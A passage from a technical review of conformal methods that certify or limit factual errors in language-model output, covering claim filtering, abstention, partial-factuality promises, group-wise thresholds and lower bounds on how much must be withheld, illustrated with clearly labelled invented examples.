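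A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, supplied the feedback on these question sets in place of a user. Its feedback matched human labels on 91.7% of about 4,300 responses. The 8.3% disagreement rate is almost as large as the error rate the method is meant to control, so the true rates could be noticeably higher or lower than the reported ones.

### Sampling several responses and showing one

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated sampling with abstention. In the experiments, Llama 3.3 70B generated 20 responses per prompt. GPT-4o estimated how likely each claim in a response was to be true if the earlier claims were true, and these estimates were multiplied to score the response. The method discards responses that score below a threshold and draws one at random from the rest. The draw also includes an option to abstain, with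 a starting weight of 10%. If all 20 responses survive, the system abstains 10% of the time. If two survive, it abstains 53% of the time, and if none do, it always abstains.

The system samples from the model's own distribution over responses, restricted to those with high scores, which in Bayesian terms is a posterior. Raising the threshold can remove a correct response and leave a wrong one, so the error rate doesn't always fall. Calibration therefore uses the worst rate at a given threshold or any stricter one. The guarantee limits how often the system gives a response with a false claim, over all prompts, with abstentions counted as correct. This rate corresponds to the 8% in the earlier example. For a finite calibration set, the proof covers a draw from the 20 samples, and it extends to the model's full distribution only as the number of samples grows.

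Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method, posterior sampling, with claim filtering on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, and both methods met their targets. The advantage of choosing whole responses was clearest in mathematics, where each step depends on earlier ones. At targets of 60% and above, claim filtering very often left incomplete solutions. With posterior sampling, the solutions the system did give were more likely to be complete as the target rose.

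The results for biographies were mixed. Posterior sampling produced biographies with more claims than claim filtering did, and GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, rated them higher. When the ratings included abstentions, claim filtering scored higher. A slightly smaller share of the biographies that posterior sampling showed were entirely true. This is compatible with its guarantee, because abstentions lower the error rate over all prompts.

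### Why the whole response suits short answers

A short answer often makes a single claim, so a guarantee on the response also covers that claim, and withholding a wrong answer loses nothing of value. In a long answer, one false detail makes the whole response count as wrong. Abstaining on Marwick's biography would withhold six true claims along with the two false ones.

Better scores can't solve this problem. If 95% of claims are true and errors are independent, a system that gives one-claim answers can meet a 10% error target without abstaining, but only 36% of 20-claim answers are free of errors. Even if its scores identified every flawed response, a system that gives 20-claim answers would have to withhold 54% of all responses to keep wrong answers to 10% of all questions, or 60% to keep them to 10% of answered questions. The withheld responses would contain 18.4 true claims out of 20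 on average.

Whether a response has a single conclusion to check matters as well as its length. Gemini's answers to Temporal Sequences could run to a paragraph, but each puzzle, unlike a biography, had one correct answer, a time window, and the judge compared the response with that. The whole response is a reasonable unit for these puzzles, as long as the user cares only about the conclusion.

Quach and colleagues saw this problem in radiology reports and added a second filter. It selects individual sentences from the sampled reports, using a threshold calibrated so that all the selected sentences are correct with probability at least 1−α, again at confidence 1−δ. A report with one invented finding can still contribute its correct sentences. Conformal factuality similarly filters the claims in a single response.

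## How does claim filtering work, and what does it certify?

Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, returns one response with its least certain claims removed, rather than a list of candidates. The method still relies on sets, because each sentence corresponds to the set of all statements that entail it. The sentence is correct exactly when the reference belongs to that set. For example, "Marwick was born in Scotland" is correct if the reference gives her birthplace as Perth, Dundee or Edinburgh. Vaguer text has a larger set, so a system can be correct more often by asserting less. Mohri and Hashimoto call this back-off, and their system does it by deleting claims.

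### From a full response to a filtered one

To filter a new response, the system splits it into claims, scores them and deletes those that score at or below the calibrated threshold. It then merges the remaining claims into running text.

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the responses, split them into claims and merge the retained claims, with a different prompt for each job. For splitting, they asked it for small, independent claims with no added information. For merging biographies, they told it that the retained claims were true and that it should use only those facts, or admit ignorance if the list was empty. The method doesn't require the model's token probabilities or weights, so it also works with models available only as an online service.

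### Scoring the claims

The score that takes the least computation is the model's stated confidence. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 rated each claim from 0 to 1 while splitting the response into claims. Mohri and Hashimoto told it to give 1 to obvious facts, such as "The earth is round", and 0 to very obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people. The rating therefore depends partly on the kind of claim, so Marwick's birthday would probably get a low score even if the model had it right.

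Their other practical score, frequency, uses five more responses to the same prompt. GPT-4 checks each claim against each new response, and the claim's score is the number of responses that contain it. For example, all five might call Marwick a botanist, while only one gives her birthday as 4 March 1871. The idea is that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it makes up, although it can repeat the same error every time. Frequency scoring takes about 13 model calls per prompt, compared with three for stated confidence.

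For comparison, Mohri and Hashimoto tested random scores, scores that favour claims near the start of the response, and an "oracle" that gives 1 to true claims and 0 to false ones. The oracle has to know which claims are true, so it only shows the best result any score could achieve. They also tried replacing each score with the claim's rank within its response, so that a threshold would remove a similar share of every response. With ranks, the share removed varied less between responses but was higher on average.

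Systems that answer from retrieved documents can check claims against those documents. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* compared stated confidence with small entailment models, which judge whether one text supports another. The entailment models did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation.

In their study of agentic retrieval, Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by similarity. They multiplied each retrieved passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and took the highest product as the score. This measures relevance more than truth, so a claim with a wrong detail on the right topic may score highly. For example, the claim that Marwick was born on 4 March 1871 closely resembles a passage that gives the date as 9 March 1871.

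### The safe threshold and the proof

For each checked response, calibration computes a safe threshold, which is the score of the response's highest-scoring false claim. In general, the safe threshold is the lowest threshold where filtering at that level or any higher one leaves only true claims.

The condition about higher thresholds is redundant when a filter only deletes claims, because raising the threshold cannot bring a false claim back. It matters for other kinds of back-off. For example, if a language model rewrote the whole text at each threshold, the version at 0.6 could be true and the version at 0.7 false. The proof requires every threshold above the safe one to be safe as well, and the definition ensures this.

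Let q be the k-th smallest of the n safe thresholds in the calibration set, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and let R be the unknown safe threshold of a new response. If R ≤ q, then q is safe for the new response, so every claim that survives filtering is true. The ranking argument for exchangeable cases gives R ≤ q a probability of k/(n+1), ignoring ties. Therefore

P(every retained claim is true) ≥ k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

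Claims can have tied scores, because frequency counts and stated confidences take only a few distinct values. Mohri and Hashimoto keep claims that score exactly at the threshold, so if the threshold is 0.8, a false claim in the new response that scores 0.8 survives. They add a little random noise to the scores to avoid such ties. Deleting claims that score exactly at the threshold makes the guarantee hold even with ties, but it can remove more true claims.

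### A worked example

Suppose that a team has checked nine biographies, with these invented results:

| Calibration response | Claims | False claims | Safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | −∞ |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0.31 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 0.42 |
| D | 11 | 2 | 0.48 |
| E | 8 | 1 | 0.53 |
| F | 10 | 3 | 0.58 |
| G | 12 | 2 | 0.66 |
| H | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| I | 9 | 1 | 0.95 |

For α = 0.2, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the team uses the eighth smallest safe threshold, 0.75. It removes all errors from eight of the nine calibration responses, or 89%. The guarantee is only 80% because the new response's safe threshold could take any of ten ranks, and eight of them are low enough.

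The team then applies the threshold to the biography of Edda Marwick:

| Claim | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Marwick was a botanist. | 0.97 | Keep |
| Marwick was Scottish. | 0.93 | Keep |
| Marwick died in Edinburgh in 1940. | 0.84 | Keep |
| Marwick's birthplace was Perth. | 0.81 | Keep |
| Marwick studied in Vienna. | 0.78 | Keep |
| Marwick won the Carrow Medal in 1912. | 0.70 | Delete (false) |
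| Marwick described two species of alpine moss. | 0.60 | Delete (true) |
| Marwick's date of birth was 4 March 1871. | 0.55 | Delete (false) |

A faithful merger could write:

> Edda Marwick was a Scottish botanist, born in Perth. She studied in Vienna and died in Edinburgh in 1940.

The filter has removed both errors and one true claim. Other error levels would have given different biographies:

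| α | Threshold | Claims kept | False claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Below 0.1 | ∞ | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.1, only the claim that Marwick was a botanist survives, because a single false claim in response I scored 0.95. Response F had three false claims but affects the threshold less, since their confidence scores were lower. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) criticises this dependence on the highest-scoring false claim in each response for leading the filter to delete many true claims.

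### What the 80% covers

The 80% applies to the filtered response as a whole, not to each claim in it. The claim about Vienna scored 0.78 and the claim that Marwick was a botanist scored 0.97. Both passed the same test, and the guarantee does not assign an individual probability to either.

The guarantee doesn't fix the average accuracy of the retained claims either. Take 100 filtered responses, 20 of which contain an error. If every response has five claims and each flawed one has a single false claim, 96% of all claims are true. But if the 20 flawed responses have ten false claims each and the other 80 have one true claim each, only 29% of all claims are true. Both cases meet the 80% target. (A variant of the method promises instead that at least a chosen fraction of the retained claims is true.)

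Empty responses complicate the interpretation further, because they count as error-free. The proof needs this convention. If every claim in a calibration response is false, only deleting everything makes it safe, and without an acceptable empty output it would have no safe threshold at all. The probability of meeting the guarantee therefore has two parts:

P(pass) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(every claim true | not empty).

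A system that returned nothing for 80% of prompts and a falsehood for the rest would meet an 80% target.

The first part can be large in practice. In their multi-hop study, Rehman and Yeh also tested a simpler system that answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, with Llama 3.1 8B and retrieved documents. The pass rates below follow from their figures and the formula above:

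| Target | Empty responses | Non-empty responses with every claim supported | All responses that pass | Retained claims that are supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% | 90.3% |
| 90% | 38.9% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| 95% | 79.0% | 88.5% | 97.6% | 86.7% |

All three targets are met only if empty responses are counted. At the 95% target, every claim is supported in 88.5% of non-empty responses. The target is also a poor predictor of the share of claims that are supported (last column), which is ten points above the 80% target but eight points below the 95% target. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* recommends reporting the share of non-empty responses and their error rate separately, which matters even more when judging whether the filtered answers are useful.

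### Is the merged text true if every claim is true?

The judge checks claims, but the user reads the text that the merger writes from them. Mohri and Hashimoto connect the two with an assumption: the reference entails the merged text if and only if it entails every retained claim. In symbols, with M for the merger and c₁, …, cₘ for the retained claims,

y\* ⇒ M(c₁, …, cₘ) if and only if y\* ⇒ cᵢ for every i.

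The guarantee requires only that true claims produce true text. If the merger drops a false claim, the text may still be true, which makes the system safer than promised. The converse, that true text comes only from true claims, matters for the upper bound, which limits how far the success rate can exceed the target.

A merger can break the first direction by adding information that the original claims don't contain. From the claims that Marwick was a botanist and that she studied in Vienna, a language model could easily write "She studied botany in Vienna". If she studied chemistry there, the merger has turned two true claims into a false sentence. Linking words such as "because" and "after" can also add statements that no judge has checked. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore warn that using a language model to repair filtered text brings back the risk of fabrication.

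*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The researchers used Llama 3 8B to merge claims into biographies that would have been 100% factual if splitting and merging had been perfectly faithful. Measured factuality was 94.4% for material from Mistral and 92.7% for material from Llama 2. The researchers examined 20 samples with errors and traced five to the merger. Two other models they tried as mergers tended to leave claims out.

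A designer can allow for such errors if their rate is known. If the merger introduces a falsehood into at most a fraction δ of responses, the merged text is error-free with probability at least 1 − α − δ. With α = 20% and δ = 2%, the guarantee falls from 80% to 78%.

Calibrating on merged text avoids the assumption. Mohri and Hashimoto describe a procedure that merges the highest-scoring claim into text and has a judge check the result, then adds the next claim and repeats until the text contains an error. The guarantee then applies to the text that users read, as long as the deployed system uses the same merger. But a biography with 35 claims could require 35 judgements of complete texts, whereas the standard procedure needs one judgement per short claim. They also suggest a less demanding safeguard, which is to show users the retained claims next to the merged text.

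The assumption also fails when claims depend on each other. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, accept that a judge can check claims one at a time in a biography, but not in a mathematical argument. In one of their examples, a solution calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. The filter deletes the second calculation but keeps the step that uses it. Each remaining step might pass a check by itself, but the reader can't follow how one leads to the next.

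### The GPT-4 experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. They used the first 50 prompts from each of three datasets: the *FActScore* biographies, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH (competition problems). They had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies, so they labelled every claim themselves before running any experiments. They used Google to check facts.

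To test the guarantee, they split the 50 responses at random into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. With n = 25 and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 21st smallest safe threshold, and the proof gives a success rate of 21/26, or 80.8%. The average results were close to the targets. Across splits, the success rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because the test sets were small.

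The close match is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent tests would provide, because all 1,000 splits reuse the same 50 responses. Random splitting also makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable by design, so the average must be near the target whatever the scores are. The test confirms that the procedure works as the theorem predicts, but not that a deployed system's users would ask questions like those in the calibration set. The researchers also measured success on the labelled claims rather than the merged text, so the test couldn't detect errors that merging introduced.

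The more informative result is how much text the filter had to delete. For this, they filtered each response with a threshold calibrated on the others. These are approximate results with frequency scoring, which offered the best trade-off of the practical scores:

| Dataset | Error-free before filtering | Error-free after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | About half |
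| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | About a tenth |

The filter was needed most for biographies, where GPT-4 made up many details. At α = 0.2, most biographies lost around half of their claims, and few lost none or all of them. The published examples include nearly complete biographies, single sentences and an admission of ignorance.

A system that could only show or withhold whole biographies would have had to withhold 50–55% of them to meet the same target, even with perfect scores. Claim filtering with imperfect scores also removed about half of the material, but most users still received a shortened biography.

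Emmenegger and colleagues used a simplified version of this method as the claim filter in their comparison with posterior sampling. Instead of using a separate splitter, they asked the model for short sentences and treated each one as a claim. In each of ten random splits, they used 632 subjects for calibration and 50 for testing. At targets below about 40%, the filter didn't need to remove any claims from the biographies, because about 40% of them were error-free before filtering.

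## Should the promise cover every claim, most claims or an average?

With the claim filter from the last section, a designer promises a response with no false claims, and keeping that promise can require deleting much of the text. The designer can make a weaker promise with the same splitter, scores and filter.

### Four promises about the same claims

Let K be the number of claims that the filter keeps in a response, and F the number of those that are false. For an empty response, the share F/K counts as zero. Four promises are common:

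| Promise | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | P(F ≥ 1) ≤ α | Few responses contain a false claim |
| Mostly true | P(F/K ≤ 1−a) ≥ 1−α | In most responses, at least a fraction a of the claims are true |
| Average share | E[F/K] ≤ α | The share of false claims, averaged over responses, is small |
| Pooled share | E[F]/E[K] ≤ α | Few claims are false in a pool drawn from many responses |

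Someone could advertise any of these as "90% factual". The following invented results show how much they can differ:

| Response | Claims kept | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| B | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| E | 0 | 0 | Counts as 0% |

Suppose that these five responses are typical of the system, and that "mostly true" means at least 90% true:

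| Promise | Error rate | Meets a 10% target? |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 3 of 5 responses (60%) | No |
| Mostly true | 1 of 5 responses (20%) | No |
| Average share | (5 + 5 + 0 + 50 + 0)/5 = 12% | No |
| Pooled share | 3 of 52 claims (5.8%) | Yes |

An error-free guarantee also limits the average share of false claims. That share is 0% in an error-free response and at most 100% in any other, so its average can't exceed the chance of an error. But the guarantee doesn't limit the pooled share, because the few responses that fail may be very long. The pooled share can also exceed the average share. If response D had 40 claims and 20 of them were false, the average share would still be 12%, but the pooled share would be 22 out of 90, or 24%.

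You can infer little about individual responses from the average share. An average of 10% could mean that half of the responses are 20% false and the other half contain nothing false. Empty responses also lower the average. Without response E, the average in the example would be 15%, but the pooled share would stay the same.

The right promise depends on how people use the text. A patient who follows every instruction in an answer needs an error-free response. A company that extracts claims from thousands of responses into a database should care about the pooled share, which is the chance that a random entry is false. The average share suits a reader who looks up a single fact, provided few responses are empty. It is the chance that a claim picked at random from a randomly chosen response is false.

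### Partial factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto call the mostly-true promise partial factuality. To calibrate for it, they give each calibration response the lowest threshold for which at least a fraction a of the retained claims are true at that threshold and at every higher one. The rest of the procedure and the ranking argument stay the same.

For Marwick's biography, the scores from the last section give:

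| Delete claims scoring at or below | Claims kept | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 0.55 | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.70 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

If a is 80%, the safe threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and the biography can keep two more claims, one of them false. If a is 85%, the safe threshold stays at 0.70 even though 0.55 would pass, because 0.60 would fail. A threshold of 0.60 deletes the true claim about mosses but keeps the false one about the medal.

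The share of true claims can therefore fall as the filter becomes stricter. For this reason, Mohri and Hashimoto prove only that the success rate is at least 1−α. They do not prove an upper bound like the one for error-free responses, so the filter may delete more claims than the promise requires.

They tested partial factuality with the required share of true claims set to 70% for biographies, 90% for Natural Questions and 80% for mathematics. The filter removed fewer claims than before, but they describe the gains as small. One likely reason is that short responses get no leeway. At 90%, a response must keep at least ten claims before one can be false.

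Mohri and Hashimoto also point out that it makes no sense to call a text "90% factual" without specifying a splitter, and that there is no generally agreed splitter. Suppose that Marwick's biography keeps seven claims, six of them true. A splitter that treats "Marwick was a Scottish botanist" as one claim instead of two would produce six claims, five of them true. The share of true claims would fall from 86% to 83% without any change to the text, so the biography would no longer meet an 85% requirement. The error-free promise is less sensitive to the choice of splitter, because combining two true claims doesn't create or remove an error.

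Another option is to limit the number of false claims. Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three per response in their experiments on biographies. Deleting a claim can't raise this count, though it can raise the share of claims that are false. But the limit treats three errors among 35 claims the same as three among four. Cherian and colleagues chose it because their scores were poor at identifying false claims in biographies. When they required zero errors and also tried to keep most of the text, the probability they could promise was rarely above 50%. They consider allowing some errors suitable where errors do little harm, for example in a list of ten holiday suggestions.

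### Controlling the average share

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to losses, which can be any number between 0 and 1. If a stricter threshold never increases the loss, calibration chooses the lowest threshold at which

(sum of the n calibration losses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used this rule to decide when a model should abstain, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer shown.

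The share of false claims doesn't meet the condition, since it can rise when the filter deletes a true claim. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, deal with this by testing each threshold separately. They work with vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and use 400 calibration images for each task. For every threshold, they compute the average share of false claims on the calibration set and add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution of losses:

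margin = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 400 and δ = 10%, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so a threshold passes a 10% test if its average on the calibration set is at most 4.6%. The method uses the lowest threshold that passes.

However, the method tries up to 20,000 thresholds. Correcting for this adds 7 percentage points, so the guaranteed level is 17% rather than the nominal 10%, and it holds for at least 90% of calibration sets. Testing only 100 thresholds would lower the guaranteed level to 13.9%. A designer should also choose the thresholds in advance, because the correction assumes a fixed list, whereas Atabuzzaman and colleagues take theirs from the calibration scores.

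They interpret the result as meaning that at least 83% of retained claims are true in expectation. But the guarantee is about the average share, and empty responses count as zero. The effect is large in their tests of LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, on 100 photographs and 100 invoices. The last column below divides the measured share by the fraction of responses that weren't empty:

| Images | Claim score | Average share false | Empty responses | Average share false in non-empty responses |
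|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Image–text similarity | 10.2% | 57% | 24% |
| Photographs | Token probability | 4.5% | 74% | 17% |
| Photographs | Yes-or-no question | 5.4% | 25% | 7% |
| Invoices | Image–text similarity | 7.3% | 77% | 32% |
| Invoices | Token probability | 7.0% | 92% | 88% |
| Invoices | Yes-or-no question | 7.5% | 40% | 12.5% |

All six systems stayed below 17%. But with token probabilities as the score, only eight invoices got a non-empty answer, and on average, 88% of the claims in those answers were false.

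The best score comes from asking the same model whether each claim is true of the image and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On the photographs, it had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for image–text similarity. The main benefit of a better score here is that far fewer users get an empty response.

Random labelling errors also lead to more empty responses. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels for the photographs, the share of empty responses rose from 25% to 53.5%. Most claims were true, so most of the flips marked true claims as false, and calibration set a stricter threshold. A judge that consistently approves false claims would loosen the threshold and could break the guarantee.

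### Is the independent case a claim or a response?

How strong a promise about a pool of claims can be depends on the number of independent cases in the calibration data, which may be small even if a few responses supply many claims. This matters for Selective Abstraction, a method that replaces uncertain claims with vaguer ones. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) defines the method's risk as the share of a text's claims that lack support, and offers a procedure for choosing a threshold that meets a target risk with high probability.

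Claims from the same response aren't independent, because errors cluster. If each response has m claims and the errors of two claims in the same response have correlation ρ, then N claims carry about as much information as

N/(1 + (m−1)ρ)

independent ones.

In the clustering example from the first section, where the model was much less accurate on a fifth of its prompts, ρ ≈ 0.17. Suppose a team checks 20 claims in each of 50 responses:

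| Calibration data | Claims checked | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 50 responses, 20 claims each | 1,000 | 236 |
| 50 responses, 40 claims each | 2,000 | 261 |
| 100 responses, 20 claims each | 2,000 | 472 |

The team doubles its information by checking twice as many responses, but gains little from checking twice as many claims in each one. The uncertainty about the error rate is about twice what the team would calculate if it treated the claims as independent. Assuming independence, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 3.4 percentage points for 1,000 claims at 90% confidence. The correct margin for the average share in 50 responses is 15.2 points. This larger margin is a worst case, but the smaller one isn't valid because the claims aren't independent.

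Each prompt and its response should therefore count as one independent case. Atabuzzaman and colleagues count this way when they use n = 400, the number of images, although each response can contain dozens of claims. If researchers instead shuffle all claims and split them at random, claims from one biography can end up in both the calibration and the test data. The test will then make the method look more reliable than it would be with new subjects.

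A designer can still promise a small pooled share while treating each response as one case. The condition E[F]/E[K] ≤ α is equivalent to

E[F − αK] ≤ 0,

so each response contributes the single number F − αK. For the five invented responses and α = 10%, these numbers add up to 3 − 5.2 = −2.2, which is below zero, as it should be for a pooled share of 5.8%. Calibration then has to establish that the true average is also below zero. This can take a lot of data if responses vary greatly in length, because a single long response full of errors can outweigh many short ones.

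### Guarantees for each topic

All four promises are marginal, meaning they hold on average across topics, so they can fail for a particular topic. The simplest remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each topic. At a 90% target, each topic needs at least nine checked responses, or the filter will delete everything for that topic.

Cherian and colleagues developed a more flexible method that makes the threshold a function of the prompt and response:

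1. Describe each response by features, such as its topic, its length or the number of people who view its subject's Wikipedia page.
2. Fit a function of these features that is at least as high as the safe threshold in a fraction 1−α of cases. This is called quantile regression.
3. Include the new response in the fit. Its safe threshold is unknown, so the method considers every possible value and uses the highest one that the fitted function still reaches.

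With topics as features and a little randomness in the cut-off, the result is

P(the response meets the promise | topic) = 1−α for every topic.

Topics can overlap. The promise can be that the response has no false claims or at most three. The guarantee applies only to groups the designer specifies in advance, and it is still an average over the prompts in each group and over possible calibration sets.

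For biographies, the thresholds varied with the number of Wikipedia page views. The success rate was then accurate for both famous and obscure people. The filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

### Learned scores and a probability for each answer

Cherian and colleagues also learned a better score to reduce how much text is deleted, a problem that better guarantees for each topic don't solve. The score combines frequency, stated confidence, the claim's position in the response and the probability the model gives to "true" when asked to judge the claim. Their algorithm adjusts the weights on these signals step by step to keep as many claims as possible on held-out data. Changing the weights also changes the threshold, and they prove that the algorithm can calculate this change.

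They tested this on several thousand medical questions answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a 90% chance of an error-free response, the learned score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for frequency alone, but still deleted most of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged the claims, and language models wrote most of the reference answers, with only 201 written by physicians.

Cherian and colleagues' other solution is to fix how much text the filter keeps and let the probability vary. For each prompt, their method predicts the highest probability of an error-free response that the filter could guarantee while keeping at least 70% of the claims. The method learns to make this prediction from separate data and keeps the probability between 50% and 90%. Calibration then sets the filter's threshold for that probability.

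In one example, a user asks how often people need a shingles vaccine. The filter deletes nearly the whole answer at a probability of 90% but keeps almost everything at 63%. The 90% version uses the frequency score and the 63% version uses the learned score, so the lower probability doesn't explain all of the difference.

The guarantee resembles that of a good weather forecaster, where it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Among responses with a stated probability between 60% and 65%, for example, the share without errors should match the average stated probability. This works only if the calibration takes the stated probability into account. When it did not, in a simulation by Cherian and colleagues, the promised and actual rates matched on average but were unrelated across individual cases. In the medical experiment, they grouped responses by stated probability, and the actual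 rates closely matched the stated ones.

Users have to understand that a probability of 63% means a 37% chance that the answer contains at least one unsupported claim, and that the questions that are hardest for the model get the lowest probabilities. Giving a probability for each answer is useful if the interface shows it and the user can check the answer, but it is poorly suited to a hospital that requires the same error rate for every answer.

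### Newer adaptive methods

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (whose method is called MACI) keeps the error rate fixed and tries to save more text by changing how the filter uses the scores. MACI sorts the claims from most to least likely to be true and multiplies their estimated probabilities. It keeps adding claims until the product falls below a threshold. If Marwick's scores were probabilities, the products would be:

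| Claims kept | Product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the filter would keep four claims. If the claims are independent, the product of their scores estimates the chance that all retained claims are true, so it is closer to the error-free promise than any single claim's score. The guarantee holds even if the claims aren't independent, because calibration corrects the threshold. MACI calibrates separately for each group and combines probability estimates from three large models.

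These are the shares of claims that the filters kept at a 90% target for error-free responses:

| Question set | One threshold for all | Cherian and colleagues' fixed-level method | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Expert questions | 13% | 17% | 15% |

On the expert questions, the 17% came with a success rate of 85%, below the target. MACI also gave more even results across groups. At an 80% target, a single threshold succeeded on 73% of the medical questions with the highest risk of false claims, while MACI succeeded on 80%.

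The 2% retention for a single threshold is surprisingly low, since Cherian and colleagues kept 24% with frequency alone on the same medical benchmark. Differences in scoring may explain the gap. MACI's three models probably produce better scores, and retention rose when it used several models instead of one, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage comes from the new filtering rule.

MACI also did better than Cherian and colleagues' adaptive version, which lets the probability vary. On biographies, the researchers set the adaptive version to keep about as many claims as MACI. It kept 26% of claims and produced error-free responses 72% of the time, compared with 28% and 90% for MACI.

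Separate thresholds for each group don't help if the prompts within a group become harder. After calibration on easier medical questions, MACI's success rates on harder ones fell to 65–77% across the three risk groups, against a target of 80%. Reweighting the calibration data to resemble the new questions brought the rates to 75–84%.

Group-wise methods require each prompt to be assigned to a group. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* avoids this requirement by training a small neural network to predict a suitable threshold from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The filter divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction and then applies one calibrated threshold to all prompts.

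The researchers tested this on eight topics with about 300 responses each and a target of 80%. The table shows how far the success rate was from the target, averaged over topics:

| Method | Needs topic labels? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | No | 3.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Predicted threshold | No | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Cherian and colleagues | Yes | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
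| Separate threshold per topic | Yes | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

For Gemma's descriptions of artworks, the success rate rose from 65% to 81%. These are averages over 100 random splits, and the results for individual topics varied more between splits with the predicted threshold than with a single threshold. The formal guarantee is also still marginal, meaning it holds on average across topics. The proof holds even if the network's predictions are bad, so it can't guarantee anything about a specific topic.

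Predicting the threshold evens out the error rates but doesn't keep more text. For Mistral, both this method and the single threshold deleted about 82% of the true claims, leaving fewer than four claims per response. The scores came from token probabilities, which identify false claims poorly.

### How much must any method withhold?

Better scores and calibration can't remove every cost. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves a lower limit for systems that either show or withhold a complete output. Let μ be the average loss if the system shows everything, M the largest possible loss, and α the target for the average loss among shown outputs. If μ is above α, the system must withhold at least

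(μ − α)/(M − α)

of its outputs.

Suppose the system shows a fraction p of its outputs. The shown outputs contribute at most αp to the overall average loss μ, and the withheld ones would contribute at most M(1−p). Therefore μ ≤ αp + M(1−p), and solving for 1−p gives the limit.

In one of Kotte's tasks, extracting names from news articles, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 24%, so it must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to bring the average loss on the rest down to 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 42% and must withhold at least 35.6%. On a set of open questions, the average loss for five models was 80%, so the minimum share withheld is 78%. A system can reach the minimum only if its score ranks outputs perfectly and enough outputs have the maximum loss. A better score can bring a system closer to the minimum, but only a more accurate model can lower it.

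The same algebra applies to the pooled promise if the cases are claims and the filter deletes them. When 25% of claims are false and the target is 10% among those kept, any filter must delete at least 15/90 (16.7%) of all claims, even if it deletes only false ones.

With realistic scores and limited data, certification often fails. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of at most 20%. Kotte could certify 51 of them with the standard Hoeffding bound, 72 with a bound that accounts for the variance of the losses, and 80 (11%) with one that accumulates evidence case by case.

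Changes in the data make this worse. In 16 tests, Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another, all with an average loss far above the 10% target. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of them, and so did thresholds that adapted to feedback. Kotte also proves that if a system gets feedback only on the outputs it shows, and the data can change in any way, no method can guarantee that its error rate always stays below the target unless it never answers. The online method of Lee, Jung and Park is consistent with this because it allows the error rate to exceed the target by an amount that shrinks over time. A monitor that also received the correct labels for withheld outputs met the target in all 16 tests, but in practice someone would have to check those outputs to provide the labels.

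## When should the unit be larger than a single claim?

A claim filter needs a splitter to take the response apart and a merger to put it back together, and both can make mistakes. Sentences avoid most of this trouble. A simple program can find where they begin and end, and a filter that deletes whole sentences leaves the wording of the others unchanged. The guarantee has the same form as before,

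P(some retained sentence contains a false statement) ≤ α,

and so does the procedure, with sentences in place of claims.

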